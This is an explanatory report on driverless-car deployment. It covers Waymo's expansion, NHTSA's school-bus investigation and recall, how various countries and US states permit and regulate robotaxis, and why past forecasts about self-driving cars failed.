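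Investors have paid for that expansion in advance. In February Waymo raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, and said the money would help it enter more than 20 additional cities during 2026. It was operating in six metropolitan areas in February and had reached 15 cities by late October, according to Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*. In October it also took out its first loan, for $5 billion. Alphabet's "Other Bets" division, which is mostly Waymo and an internet business, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million. Waymo must repay the loan whether or not its cars can use freeways, so the pressure to grow may increase.

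Waymo's pauses are evidence that it did not put its growth target above everything else. It paused freeway service in May, when it was already far short of a million rides, and its California ridership fell over the summer. Hubbard thinks the pause may explain the fall, though the fleet was growing and demand may simply have been weak.

In one week in late October, Waymo announced nearly 250 square miles of new territory in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Its cars had been driving into closed freeway lanes since the start of that month. Opening more city streets while freeway closures remained a problem may have been reasonable, since the risks are different. Keeping the freeway service open until November is harder to defend. Commercial pressure could have influenced that decision, as could a belief that the next software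 update would work, but no public document shows which did.

Growth has not made Waymo's cars crash more often in California. They had 201 collisions in the third quarter, down from 291, although they drove 18% more miles. The rate of 6.0 per million miles was the lowest in the seven quarters of comparable data, which count even minor contact as a collision.

Remote support has not become more efficient in the same way. Waymo refused to tell Senator Markey how often its cars get help, but the state data include 161,824 stops in which remote staff helped a car, or about one every 200 miles. The rate did not change from the previous quarter. If it stays the same, a fleet that drives twice as far will need about twice as much remote help, even if it drives many of the extra miles without passengers.

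### Competition in China and with China

Chinese operators compete for investors in much the same way. Pony.ai and WeRide listed in Hong Kong on the same day in November 2025, and both report their fleet sizes every quarter. To meet its year-end target of 3,500 robotaxis, Pony.ai had to add more than 700 in the last three months of 2026. Such targets could encourage a company to put cars on the road before its support staff can handle them. But nobody has shown that this contributed to Baidu's mass stoppage in Wuhan.

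Competition with China has become an argument for lighter American rules. When Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced a new federal framework for self-driving vehicles in April 2025, he described a race with China to innovate and promised to cut red tape. The framework also eased crash reporting. Supporters reason that with fewer delays, American companies will reach large scale sooner and then be better placed to win customers abroad.

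The argument is stronger for foreign markets than for American streets. A US rule bars Chinese self-driving software from new cars starting with the 2027 model year, so Baidu could not replace Waymo in San Francisco even if California's rules were very strict. The two companies compete in cities such as London, but local regulators there decide what is safe enough. The two industries are also linked, since Waymo's newest van comes from the Chinese carmaker Zeekr.

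### Evidence against the racing argument

Waymo, which became the American leader, was known for years for being slow. Australian Financial Review (2021) reported that its sluggish pace had frustrated some executives, citing people familiar with a series of departures from the company. Uber's haste, by contrast, led to long delays after the Tempe crash. Pressure seems to have been greatest at companies that were behind, which suggests that a clear leader can more easily be cautious than a close rival can.

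Waymo's example does not prove that caution wins, though, because Alphabet has been an unusually patient owner. A cautious company with an impatient owner may not survive long enough to benefit.

Companies also have a reason to want their rivals to be safe. After the Tempe crash, Toyota and Nvidia suspended their road tests, although Waymo and General Motors did not. Surveys by the American Automobile Association found that the share of US drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% the following spring. This shared damage gives the industry a motive to support common standards. It does less to restrain any one company, because a careless operator keeps all the benefit of moving first while its competitors suffer part of the damage from a crash.

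The most serious objection is that delay can also injure people. Waymo has about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than its human benchmark. At 4 million miles a week, that is about 12 fewer injury crashes a week if every robotaxi mile replaces a mile of human driving. In California, however, nearly 48% of Waymo's miles in the third quarter had no rider aboard. If only the miles with riders replace private driving, the reduction is about five injury crashes a week, or roughly 270 a year. It would be smaller still if some riders would otherwise have walked or taken a bus.

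Delaying deployment by a year can do substantial harm, but only if the car is already safer than the drivers it replaces. In 2018, Uber had no evidence that its cars were safer, and its test cars could not reliably go 13 miles without human help.

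## How incidents lead to investigations, recalls and new rules

No federal agency normally tests an automated driving system (ADS) before it carries passengers, so NHTSA relies on hearing about failures and acting on them. A company reports a crash, NHTSA investigates, the company files a recall, and NHTSA can investigate again if the remedy seems inadequate. Waymo's trouble with school buses led to an investigation, a recall and another investigation, but there was no crash to report because its cars hit nobody.

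### Reporting a crash

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving an ADS or a Level 2 driver-assistance system. It applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. A robotaxi can count as involved without touching anything, for example if it swerves and causes two other cars to collide. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025, with two deadlines for robotaxi companies:

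| Deadline | Crashes covered |
|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | Somebody dies or goes to the hospital; a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist; an airbag deploys; or a vehicle needs towing |
| The 15th of the following month | Other crashes with more than $1,000 of expected property damage, or with less damage if the robotaxi was the only vehicle or hit another vehicle or object |

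The reporting deadline runs from when the company hears an allegation, even from a news report, so it can't wait to confirm the facts before reporting. A late, incomplete or false report can bring penalties of up to $27,874 a day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The previous version of NHTSA's crash-reporting order gave companies one day to report the most serious crashes and required a report of every crash involving an automated driving system, however small. According to NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), the agency often took several days to follow up anyway, and most companies contacted it directly after a notable crash. NHTSA estimates that its changes cut the paperwork from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208.

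If that account is right, the longer deadline does little harm, but excluding the smallest crashes from the reporting requirement may do more. A company no longer has to report that a driver bumped the back of its stationary robotaxi and did $600 of damage. One such bump means very little, but a hundred might show that the cars stop when other drivers don't expect it. The change also means crash counts from before and after June 2025 are not directly comparable.

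A company may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the ADS, whether the car was inside its operational design domain (ODD), and the written description of the crash. NHTSA still sees all three, but without them outsiders will struggle to work out why a crash happened. Even the unredacted data have contained basic errors. NHTSA found that some companies had reported Level 2 systems as ADSs, and vice versa.

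The order covers only crashes, which is its largest gap. If a robotaxi drives past a school bus or into a closed lane without hitting anything, the order does not require a report. NHTSA may still investigate, but it has to learn about the event some other way.

### Opening an investigation

NHTSA's defects office usually starts with a preliminary evaluation to assess whether there may be a safety defect and how widespread it is. The agency opened one five days after a Waymo car hit a girl in Santa Monica. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) lists a crash report filed under the Standing General Order as the prompt.

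Several crashes together can reveal a pattern. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin involving cars from Avride, another robotaxi developer. A safety driver was on board in all 16. Some of the cars had changed lanes into other vehicles or failed to slow for stopped ones. NHTSA opened its evaluation on May 6, 2026. By August 20, Avride had filed a recall of 223 vehicles because their software might change lanes without yielding. It planned to update them all by the end of the month.

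### Recalling cars that never left the fleet

A manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to tell NHTSA and provide a remedy. Waymo owns its whole fleet, so it has no buyers to notify. In its school-bus filing, published by NHTSA, the company entered "No Dealers" and "No Owners" where the form asks for notification dates.

NHTSA received Waymo's recall filing for 3,067 vehicles on December 10, 2025, 23 days after Waymo had finished updating them. The recall therefore did not change how the cars drove, but it put the fault and the dates of the fix on the public record. It also gave NHTSA a specific claim to check, that the cars no longer had the defect.

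A company can also limit where its cars drive as an interim remedy, as Waymo did in the flood recall. NHTSA accepted Waymo's recall filing but told the company to send an amended one describing the final remedy.

### The first school-bus reports

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta pulled out of a side street beside a school bus that had stopped with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and continued down its other side. A local television station, WXIA-TV, broadcast a video of the incident, as Wessling (2025) reports in *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures*.

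NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Waymo on October 17. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists only one media report as evidence, but the agency reasoned that similar incidents had very probably happened already, given how many miles Waymo's cars were driving.

Waymo's monitoring had also detected an event on September 22, possibly the same one. In October, its engineers noticed that the cars were passing school buses more often and traced the behavior to the August software release. On October 30, a company committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next scheduled release. So Waymo's internal checks were working, but the public learned of the problem from television.

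The best evidence came from Austin, where the school district's buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing them. On November 20, the district sent Waymo a letter listing 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one, according to The Washington Times, a Waymo drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car. Five incidents happened after Waymo's assurance of a fix, but some of those cars may not have had the new software yet, because Waymo installed it gradually between November 5 and 17.

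The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were traveling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email sent on NHTSA's behalf, Topka (2025) asked the company whether it would comply. Axios reports that Waymo refused because it believed its recent fixes were sufficient.

This was a weak reason to refuse. The district wanted a temporary limit until it could trust the fix, and Waymo later accepted similar limits for floods and freeways. A pause at school times would have kept Waymo's cars off the road during some of its busiest hours, but a narrower limit would have been hard to design because school buses stop on ordinary streets throughout a city.

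### NHTSA's questions

On December 3, the agency sent Waymo a list of twelve requests, with answers due by January 20. An information request has legal force, and ignoring one carries the same daily penalties as failing to report a crash. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) demanded:

- an explanation of when the ADS or a remote worker may decide to pass a stopped school bus
- every relevant complaint, citation and lawsuit from the previous three years
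- video of each incident, from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation to 30 seconds after it
- relevant changes to the system since March 2020, plus any planned for the next 120 days
- the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus

The last item matters most for judging the cars because NHTSA could use it to calculate how often a Waymo fails per bus it encounters. Nobody can calculate that rate from a list of violations alone. Waymo may ask to keep its answers confidential, so the public may never see that figure.

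It would also allow a fair comparison with human drivers. Austin's school district recorded thousands of illegal passes that school year, and officials attributed the vast majority to human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet. But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymos, so the totals don't show which is more likely to pass a given bus illegally. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall.

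### Violations after the fix

The district let Waymo test two of its cars around seven school buses for four hours, but an official said two or three more violations followed. On January 12, 2026, a car passed a bus after a remote worker wrongly told it that the bus had no active signals. Two days later, another car passed a bus on a route for children with special needs. Education Week (2026) reports that the district had counted 23 violations by late January.

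The NTSB, which investigates the cause of an incident but can't order a recall, opened its own investigation on January 23. It named Waymo and the school district as parties to the investigation, as it often does with the organizations involved. Within six weeks it had reported the remote worker's mistake. This was useful because Waymo's recall had described only a software fault.

NHTSA took much longer to act on the later violations. On November 6, 2026, it closed its preliminary evaluation and opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. The query, RQ26006, covers 2,895 vehicles. According to a filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after November 17, 2025, when Waymo finished the update. The agency will also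 look for the causes of those later incidents and could press Waymo for a new or wider recall.

Most of the incidents came after the fix partly because that period was longer. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and about six months of the school year remained afterward. If the cars had illegally passed 20 school buses in the first two months and 30 in the next six, most of the incidents would have come after the fix, even though the monthly number had halved from 10 to 5. The fleet was also growing, so the rate per mile would have fallen by more than half.

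NHTSA has kept the total confidential, so outsiders can't test this explanation. Even if it is correct, it would not fully excuse Waymo, because a safety recall is supposed to remove a defect, not just make it less common. Waymo reports no citations since March, which is consistent with a later improvement, but the cars would still have kept passing buses for months after the company declared the problem fixed.

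### From incidents to new rules

A recall binds only the company that files it. If several companies might make the same mistake, or if the law has no way to deal with it, regulators need a general rule.

California's traffic law was written as if every car had a driver who could receive a ticket. Since July 1, 2026, under Assembly Bill 1777, a state law passed in 2024, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice to the company, which has to pass it on to the DMV. San Bruno police had no such option when they stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in 2025. The notices give the DMV a record of violations that caused no crash, which the federal order does not collect, but they are not fines and they cover only violations that an officer is there to see.

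California adopted other rules, including the 30-second limit on answering emergency calls, in response to years of complaints from emergency crews. Emergency officials can now tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area.

Rulemaking is slow. California adopted its rules on reporting immobilized cars 39 months after San Francisco's January 2023 complaint about blocked traffic, while Waymo took 56 days to get its first school-bus fix into every car. Rules take longer partly because the public and the companies can comment on them, and a mistaken rule is also harder to correct than software.

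In July 2026, the head of NHTSA said there was a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency vehicles and told companies to address it quickly, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). A week later, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the federal government was developing requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road.

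One planned rule would eventually define skills that an automated driving system must demonstrate in objective, repeatable tests. The rule's entry, published by OMB, the White House budget office, shows that NHTSA would first ask the public how to assess these systems, so binding tests are probably a long way off.

Such tests could catch a car that never stops for school buses, but they might have missed Waymo's fault. Its cars often did stop, then moved off when the ADS calculated that they were blocking the bus. To find it, a tester would have had to arrange the vehicles to trigger that calculation.

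### What this system can miss

In the school-bus case, NHTSA acted after one video and no injuries, so the criticism that regulators wait for people to get hurt is only partly true there. Near misses are usually much more common than injuries, so a regulator that takes them seriously can often act in time. But acting on near misses gives no protection against a fault that kills somebody the first time it appears.

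The system also depends on somebody noticing incidents. Cruise left the dragging of a pedestrian out of its report to NHTSA in 2023, despite the threat of penalties. In Austin, regulators did not have to rely on Waymo's word because the school buses had cameras. Districts in other cities may have no such footage, so the 19 violations documented in Austin and the six in Atlanta may reflect camera coverage as much as how the cars drove.

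A recall can also be too narrow. Waymo defined the school-bus defect by its cause and linked 12 citations to that fault, but Austin alone had listed 19 violations by November 20. Police may not have issued a citation for every violation, but the fault also may not have caused them all. It did not cause the remote worker's mistake in January.

Waymo could have completely fixed the fault described in its recall and still had cars that drove past school buses that were loading or unloading. NHTSA's information request avoided this problem by covering any such passing, whatever the reason.

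## How countries decide who may run driverless cars

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, so Waymo did not need NHTSA's approval before putting its cars on public roads. European countries use type approval, which means a public authority must examine and approve a vehicle model before the company can sell it. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, adds that the United States has no federal regulation for automated driving systems (ADSs). A company can therefore certify a robotaxi's brakes and headlights without showing federal regulators that the car stops for school buses.

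American states partly fill this gap, because they license drivers and write traffic law. Other countries divide the job between national and local authorities:

| Place | Who approves before launch | What the company has to show | Who can stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Nobody, unless the car needs an exemption | That the vehicle meets existing standards, by its own certification | NHTSA, for a safety defect |
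| California | DMV, then the utilities commission | Test miles, a safety case and a passenger safety plan | Either agency |
| Texas | State DMV, since May 2026 | Mostly the company's own signed statements | State DMV |
| Arizona | Nobody | A signed statement and a plan for dealing with police | The state, as its governor did with Uber |
| United Kingdom | Transport secretary, with local consent for taxi-like services | Safety at least equal to a careful and competent driver's | Transport secretary |
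| Germany | Federal vehicle authority, then a state authority for the area | That the car can drive there and reach a safe stop without a driver | Either authority |
| China | City governments, within national pilot rules | Staged trials, usually in that city | City governments |
| Japan | Transport ministry for the car, prefecture for the service | An approved ADS and an operating plan | The prefecture's public safety commission |
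| Dubai | Roads and Transport Authority | Technical tests and a licensed operator | The same authority |

### California's permits

The California DMV must approve a company's application before the company can put driverless cars into service. Since April 2026, the company has also had to submit a safety case and test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). The earlier rules set no minimum distance.

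Waymo's whole fleet drives 50,000 miles in about two hours. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have about 0.19 injury crashes over that distance. A car with ten times that crash rate would still have a 15% chance of driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash. The 50,000-mile rule can stop a company that has hardly tested its car, but it can't distinguish a good car from a mediocre one, so DMV staff have to rely on the safety case.

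Approval from the California Public Utilities Commission can add months. The DMV expanded Waymo's permitted area in November 2025, but Waymo still needed the commission's approval to carry passengers in San Diego, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. In its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), dated August 14, the commission approved an updated passenger safety plan for an expanded area and a new vehicle. If this was the same expansion, the two approvals came almost nine months apart, though Waymo may have spent some of that time preparing its plan.

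The April rules also gave the DMV milder penalties. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so in August 2023 it had to negotiate a voluntary fleet cut with Cruise. According to the California State Assembly, the DMV had taken action against only two companies in eight years, perhaps because its penalties were so drastic. It can now reduce a company's fleet, hours or operational design domain (ODD), or require a safety driver. These powers suit a case like Waymo's freeway failures.

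### Lighter states

In Arizona, a company may start running driverless cars once it files a statement that they can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition. Texas was similarly permissive from 2017 until a 2025 law introduced a state authorization, which companies have needed since May 28, 2026. The Texas DMV can now suspend or restrict a company whose cars endanger the public, but the state still sets no test mileage and has no equivalent of California's second agency. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) introduced the law to viewers with two recent Waymo incidents, one involving floodwater and the other an attempt to drive the wrong way in a carpool lane.

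Twenty-six states, with 58% of the population, authorize driverless vehicles, according to *BUILD America 250 Act*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece that favors federal rules. Differences between state rules matter most to trucking companies, whose vehicles routinely cross state lines. Driverless trucks have also met public resistance and lawsuits as states write their rules, according to *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026).

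### What Congress has not passed

The main federal proposal for cars is the SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced on February 5, 2026. Its purpose, according to U.S. Congress' *Safely Ensuring Lives Future Deployment and Research In Vehicle Evolution Act* (2026), is to amend NHTSA's authority over vehicles with an ADS. Smart Cities Dive reported that an earlier draft would have required companies to send NHTSA a safety case and stopped states from regulating cars that had one on file. Companies could have certified the safety case themselves, without anyone else's approval, whereas European authorities examine the same kind of document.

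Debbie Dingell, a Democrat, had co-written that draft, but bipartisan agreement did not last. The bill advanced by only 12 votes to 11 on February 10, according to *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* (Briceno, 2026). Briceno attributes the vote to the full House Energy and Commerce Committee, but the committee's *Memorandum for February 10, 2026, Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Markup* (2026) shows that a subcommittee held it.

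A bill covering commercial vehicles such as driverless trucks did much better. The House transportation committee approved the BUILD America 250 Act by 62 votes to 2 on May 22. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) lists its main requirements. Manufacturers would have to show in a safety case that a truck performs at least as safely as a human-driven one. Remote drivers and fallback staff would have to work in the United States, and their monitoring time would count toward the legal limit on driving hours. The bill would probably not affect Waymo's use of remote staff in the Philippines, because it does not cover ordinary robotaxis.

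Neither bill appears to have become law by early December. Congress extended the existing transportation law until December 11, according to Wilson's *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer* (2026). Transportation for America (2026), a campaign group, had already concluded in July that this Congress, which ends in early January, would not pass a replacement. Unfinished bills lapse then, including a July proposal for national standards to keep driverless cars out of emergency crews' way, described in ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis blocking first responders* (2026).

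Meanwhile, the administration is removing old requirements faster than it is adding new ones. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* covers a June proposal to drop the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars. In its national strategy of September 3, the administration promises "the first safety standards for automated vehicle competency," according to the US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*. Competency standards are much harder to write because federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective, as Sidley explains. Engineers can specify what a brake pedal must do, but nobody has yet written a comparable test of whether a car uses good judgment when driving past a school.

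### Britain, Germany and the European Union

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 holds self-driving vehicles to a higher standard than the average driver's. The government must frame its safety principles so that these vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and make the roads safer overall. Whether a vehicle is compared with a careful driver or an average one could decide a case like the Santa Monica collision, where the dispute is over how slowly a careful driver would have passed the school.

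Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates the company responsible for how the car drives from the licensed operator that runs it when nobody inside is in charge. One company may fill both roles. A passenger service also needs a permit, and if the service resembles a taxi, the local licensing authority must consent. London can therefore block a robotaxi service, whereas Texas law prevents Austin from doing so.

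The British government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 it brought forward the first small commercial pilots without safety drivers to spring 2026. Progress since then has been modest by American standards. Baidu was still only testing in London that autumn.

Germany acted earlier, with a 2021 law that allows Level 4 vehicles on public roads in approved areas. The federal vehicle authority approves the model, the authority responsible under state law approves the area, and the car then has to be registered. A human "technical supervisor" must be able to switch the car off remotely or clear a maneuver that it proposes. The supervisor does not have to watch continuously, so the job resembles remote assistance more than remote driving. Five years later, none of the six large operators compared earlier runs its main service in Germany, so an early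 law was evidently not enough by itself to attract one.

The European Union created its own type approval for fully automated vehicles in 2022. Under the small-series scheme, a company can register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type a year, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). The regulation, from March 2026, begins to lift this cap, starting with automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 kilometers per hour. Its test scenarios are unusually detailed. Testers place the smallest road user that the car can detect behind a curve, on a ramp or in the middle of a parking space, and the car has to avoid every collision. Regulators can demand this in a parking garage because a slow car can stop almost at once and the list of situations is short. A similar list for a city would leave out many of the rare situations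 a car could meet.

### A UN regulation due in January

On June 24, 2026, a UN vehicle forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, in two votes under two treaties. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), the 1958 treaty allows a vehicle produced in one member country to be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 treaty, which has the same rules but no mutual recognition.

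The rules require manufacturers to use credible tests, monitor their cars in service, record safety data and submit to audits of how they manage safety, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The car must drive at least as safely as a competent human. Sidley found no numerical performance requirements in the draft. Under the draft, for instance, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision," so an authority must decide what counts as causing one.

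The version under the 1958 treaty, UN Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in early December. The UN notified member countries on July 30, and the regulation takes effect six months later unless more than one-fifth of the 62 members, or at least 13, object (United Nations, 2026). That many objections are unlikely, since the countries that voted in June agreed unanimously. UN News had expected the rules to take effect within about a month, which conflicts with the six-month period in the notice.

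The new rules do not change American law, and Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy them into its own regulations. China is more likely to build on them. Its industry ministry plans mandatory standards with more detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reports that officials had finished drafting the standard by June and were seeking final approval.

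### Local permits in China, Japan and the Emirates

Until that standard arrives, Chinese companies mostly seek approval city by city. They begin with a safety driver in the car, then apply to remove the driver, carry passengers and charge fares. National ministries set the outer limits. The transport ministry's trial guidelines of December 2023 call for at least one remote safety officer for every three driverless taxis. At that ratio, Waymo's fleet of 3,000 cars in February 2026 would have needed 1,000 people on duty instead of 70. The guidelines are not a statute, and city governments have considerable freedom in running their pilots.

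Japan has allowed Level 4 driverless services since April 2023. A prefecture's public safety commission must approve each service after hearing from the local mayor. The first service ran slow carts along a fixed route in the small town of Eiheiji. When a cart touched a parked bicycle in October 2023, the service stopped for months. That was a very cautious response to a collision that hurt nobody, and it was practical because few people depended on the carts.

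In the United Arab Emirates, each emirate's transport authority can license robotaxi companies and plan the service with them. Dubai wants a quarter of all journeys to be driverless by 2030, so the authority that judges whether the cars are safe also has a target for deploying them. That may speed up approvals, but it also gives the regulator a reason to overlook problems.

### Who answers for the car

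Traffic law usually punishes drivers, and injured people usually claim against them. The table shows who is legally responsible instead when a car has nobody at the controls.

| Place | Who answers for traffic offenses | Who pays an injured person first | What authorities can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The company, through notices without fines | Whoever is liable, with $5 million of cover required | Crashes, stranded cars, system failures and mileage |
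| Texas | The owner of the ADS | Whoever is liable | Federal crash reports |
| United Kingdom | The authorized company or licensed operator | The car's insurer | Safety information required under the authorization |
| Germany | Keeper, supervisor and manufacturer, each for set duties | The keeper's insurer, up to €10 million for deaths and injuries | Stored driving data, on request |
| Shenzhen, China | The car's owner or manager | The owner or manager, if the car was at fault | Driving data sent to the city |
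| Japan | The company running the service | The compulsory insurer | Operating records, on request |
| Dubai | The licensed operator | The operator | Incident reports |

The third column matters most to someone who has been hurt. In Britain, the insurer pays when a self-driving car causes the harm and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. In most American states, the injured person may have to prove that the company was negligent or the product defective. Proving either could require expert analysis of software the company keeps secret, although companies often settle. The EU is making such claims easier with new product liability rules, which treat software as a product and apply to goods sold after December 9, 2026.

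British law also makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information from the regulator or give it false information, and the offense is more serious if someone then dies or is badly injured. The prospect of a personal conviction might have deterred Cruise's managers more than the $500,000 the company paid for its false report to NHTSA.

California's data rules are unusual because they cover more than crashes. The State Assembly reports that companies no longer have to count how often a safety driver took over, a number that depended partly on how nervous the driver was. Companies now report stuck cars, system failures and total mileage, and for test cars they must also report hard braking on faster roads. If the federal government stopped collecting crash reports, companies would still have to send them to California in the same format.

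### The evidence only deployment can supply

Regulators can require proof of safety before launch, but hardly any company can provide it. If regulators instead wait for defects to appear, they let companies collect that proof on public roads, among people who never agreed to take part.

The EU's cap offers a way between the two, because it limits how many people a bad car can endanger but still allows enough driving to produce good evidence about injuries. If 1,500 cars each drove roughly 900 miles a week, the average for a Waymo car, they would cover about 70 million miles a year. Human drivers would have about 260 injury crashes over that distance by the American benchmarks, so a regulator could tell within a year whether the cars were much safer or more dangerous. There would be only one or two fatal crashes, too few for a useful comparison.

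Approval before launch would not have caught Waymo's school-bus fault, because the company released the faulty software years after it began driverless service. A regulator could review every release, but this would delay fixes as well as faulty updates. The UN rules instead require authorities to audit how a company manages safety and monitors its cars. That is more practical, though Waymo's published safety process was already elaborate when it released the faulty software.

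### Whether strict rules work better

Nobody has shown whether strict or light regulation produces safer robotaxis. Federal reports list 1,352 crashes involving self-driving cars in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas, according to the State Assembly. Without mileage for every company, these totals mostly reflect where the cars drive.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study allows a fairer comparison because it covers one company's cars. Waymo's advantage over human drivers was about the same in lightly regulated Phoenix as in Los Angeles, but only about half as large in San Francisco, which has the same state rules as Los Angeles. Streets, traffic and the human benchmark therefore probably matter more than the permit system. Severe crashes do not show which state's rules are safer either, since Uber's happened in Arizona and Cruise's in California.

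Light rules seem to allow faster launches. Waymo moved from its first driverless trips to public rides much sooner in Austin and Miami than in San Francisco and Los Angeles. But it entered the California cities first, with less experience and older software, so the rules explain only part of the gap. California's rules also have not kept the service small. Wealthy, crowded cities can attract a company despite the paperwork, and the state still had most of Waymo's rides in September 2026.

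Comparisons between countries are weaker still. The Straits Times, citing the International Energy Agency, reports that the United States and China together had about 8,000 robotaxis by the end of 2025. But the two countries also have the largest home markets and most of the leading developers, so their rules may not explain the size of their fleets. Chinese operators also publish no crash record comparable to Waymo's. A fair test would need similar cars on similar streets under different rules, with every operator reporting its crashes and driverless miles in the same way.

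## Why forecasts of driverless cars failed, and what that says about AI timelines

Rinehart (2024), in *Your Autonomous Vehicle Ride Might Take a While*, cites a Business Insider projection that 10 million self-driving cars would be on the road by 2020. In 2025, the American and Chinese robotaxi fleets together came to less than a thousandth of that number. For a time, Rinehart cited Elon Musk's forecasts about cars whenever he wanted to show that AI in general was overhyped. Whether that argument is fair depends on why the car forecasts failed.

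### What people predicted

Chris Urmson, who ran Google's self-driving project, was more careful than some reports of his forecast suggest. In his 2015 TED talk, *How a driverless car sees the road*, he said it was hard to say when the cars would be ready. He added that his 11-year-old son could get a driver's license in four and a half years, and that his team was determined to keep that from happening. MyJoyOnline reported this as a goal of making the technology standard on roads within five years.

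Other forecasters hedged less. IBTimes UK's *Lyft president predicts 'majority' of its rides will be in self-driving cars* quotes a forecast by John Zimmer, co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft. Ford (2016) announced its target in a press release. Musk's forecasts below come from Rinehart and from Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s Worst Predictions and Broken Promises of the Past 15 Years*.

Two forecasters did better. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions in January 2018 and has scored them every year since, most recently in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*. Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, looks back on a 2013 forecast in *On Making an impossibly accurate prediction on robocars*.

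| Who and when | Forecast | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urmson, 2015 | On his son needing a license: "My team and I are committed to making sure that doesn't happen" | Late 2019 | Waymo had a small paid service near Phoenix, mostly with safety drivers |
| Zimmer, 2016 | "a fully autonomous fleet of cars will provide the majority of Lyft rides" | 2021 | Lyft closed its self-driving project that year |
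| Ford, 2016 | A "high-volume, fully autonomous SAE level 4-capable vehicle in commercial operation" | 2021 | Ford had no such car and stopped funding Argo AI in 2022 |
| Musk, 2013 | Tesla will make self-driving cars | 2016 | Tesla released a video that a former engineer says he helped stage |
| Musk, 2019 | "I feel very confident predicting autonomous robotaxis for Tesla next year" | 2020 | Tesla first offered rides without a monitor in January 2026 |
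| Musk, 2019 | "a car with no steering wheels or pedals" | 2021 | The Cybercab first carried passengers in September 2026 |
| Templeton, 2013 | Robotaxis reach London | June 22, 2026 | Companies were testing and waiting for permission |
| Brooks, 2018 | Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo was in 15 cities by October 2026 |
| Brooks, 2018 | A driverless taxi that picks up and drops off anywhere in part of a major city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo opened a similar service to everyone in San Francisco in 2024 |

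Templeton named his date as a joke, but he based it on his real estimates. Chan (2026) reports that the British start-up Wayve was already testing in London's traffic that February, ahead of government trials due in the spring. Calling the forecast "impossibly" accurate overstates its accuracy, because the companies were still waiting for regulators. But Templeton's forecast, made 13 years ahead, was far closer than the one Musk made a year ahead.

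Brooks's record is harder to judge because most of his forecasts take the form "no earlier than." They can fail only if something happens too soon, so a person who thought robotaxis would never arrive would have scored even better. His clearest miss was Waymo's San Francisco service, which came too early. He concedes that it "looks and feels like" the one he had not expected for another eight years, but he does not fully count it because remote staff help the cars.

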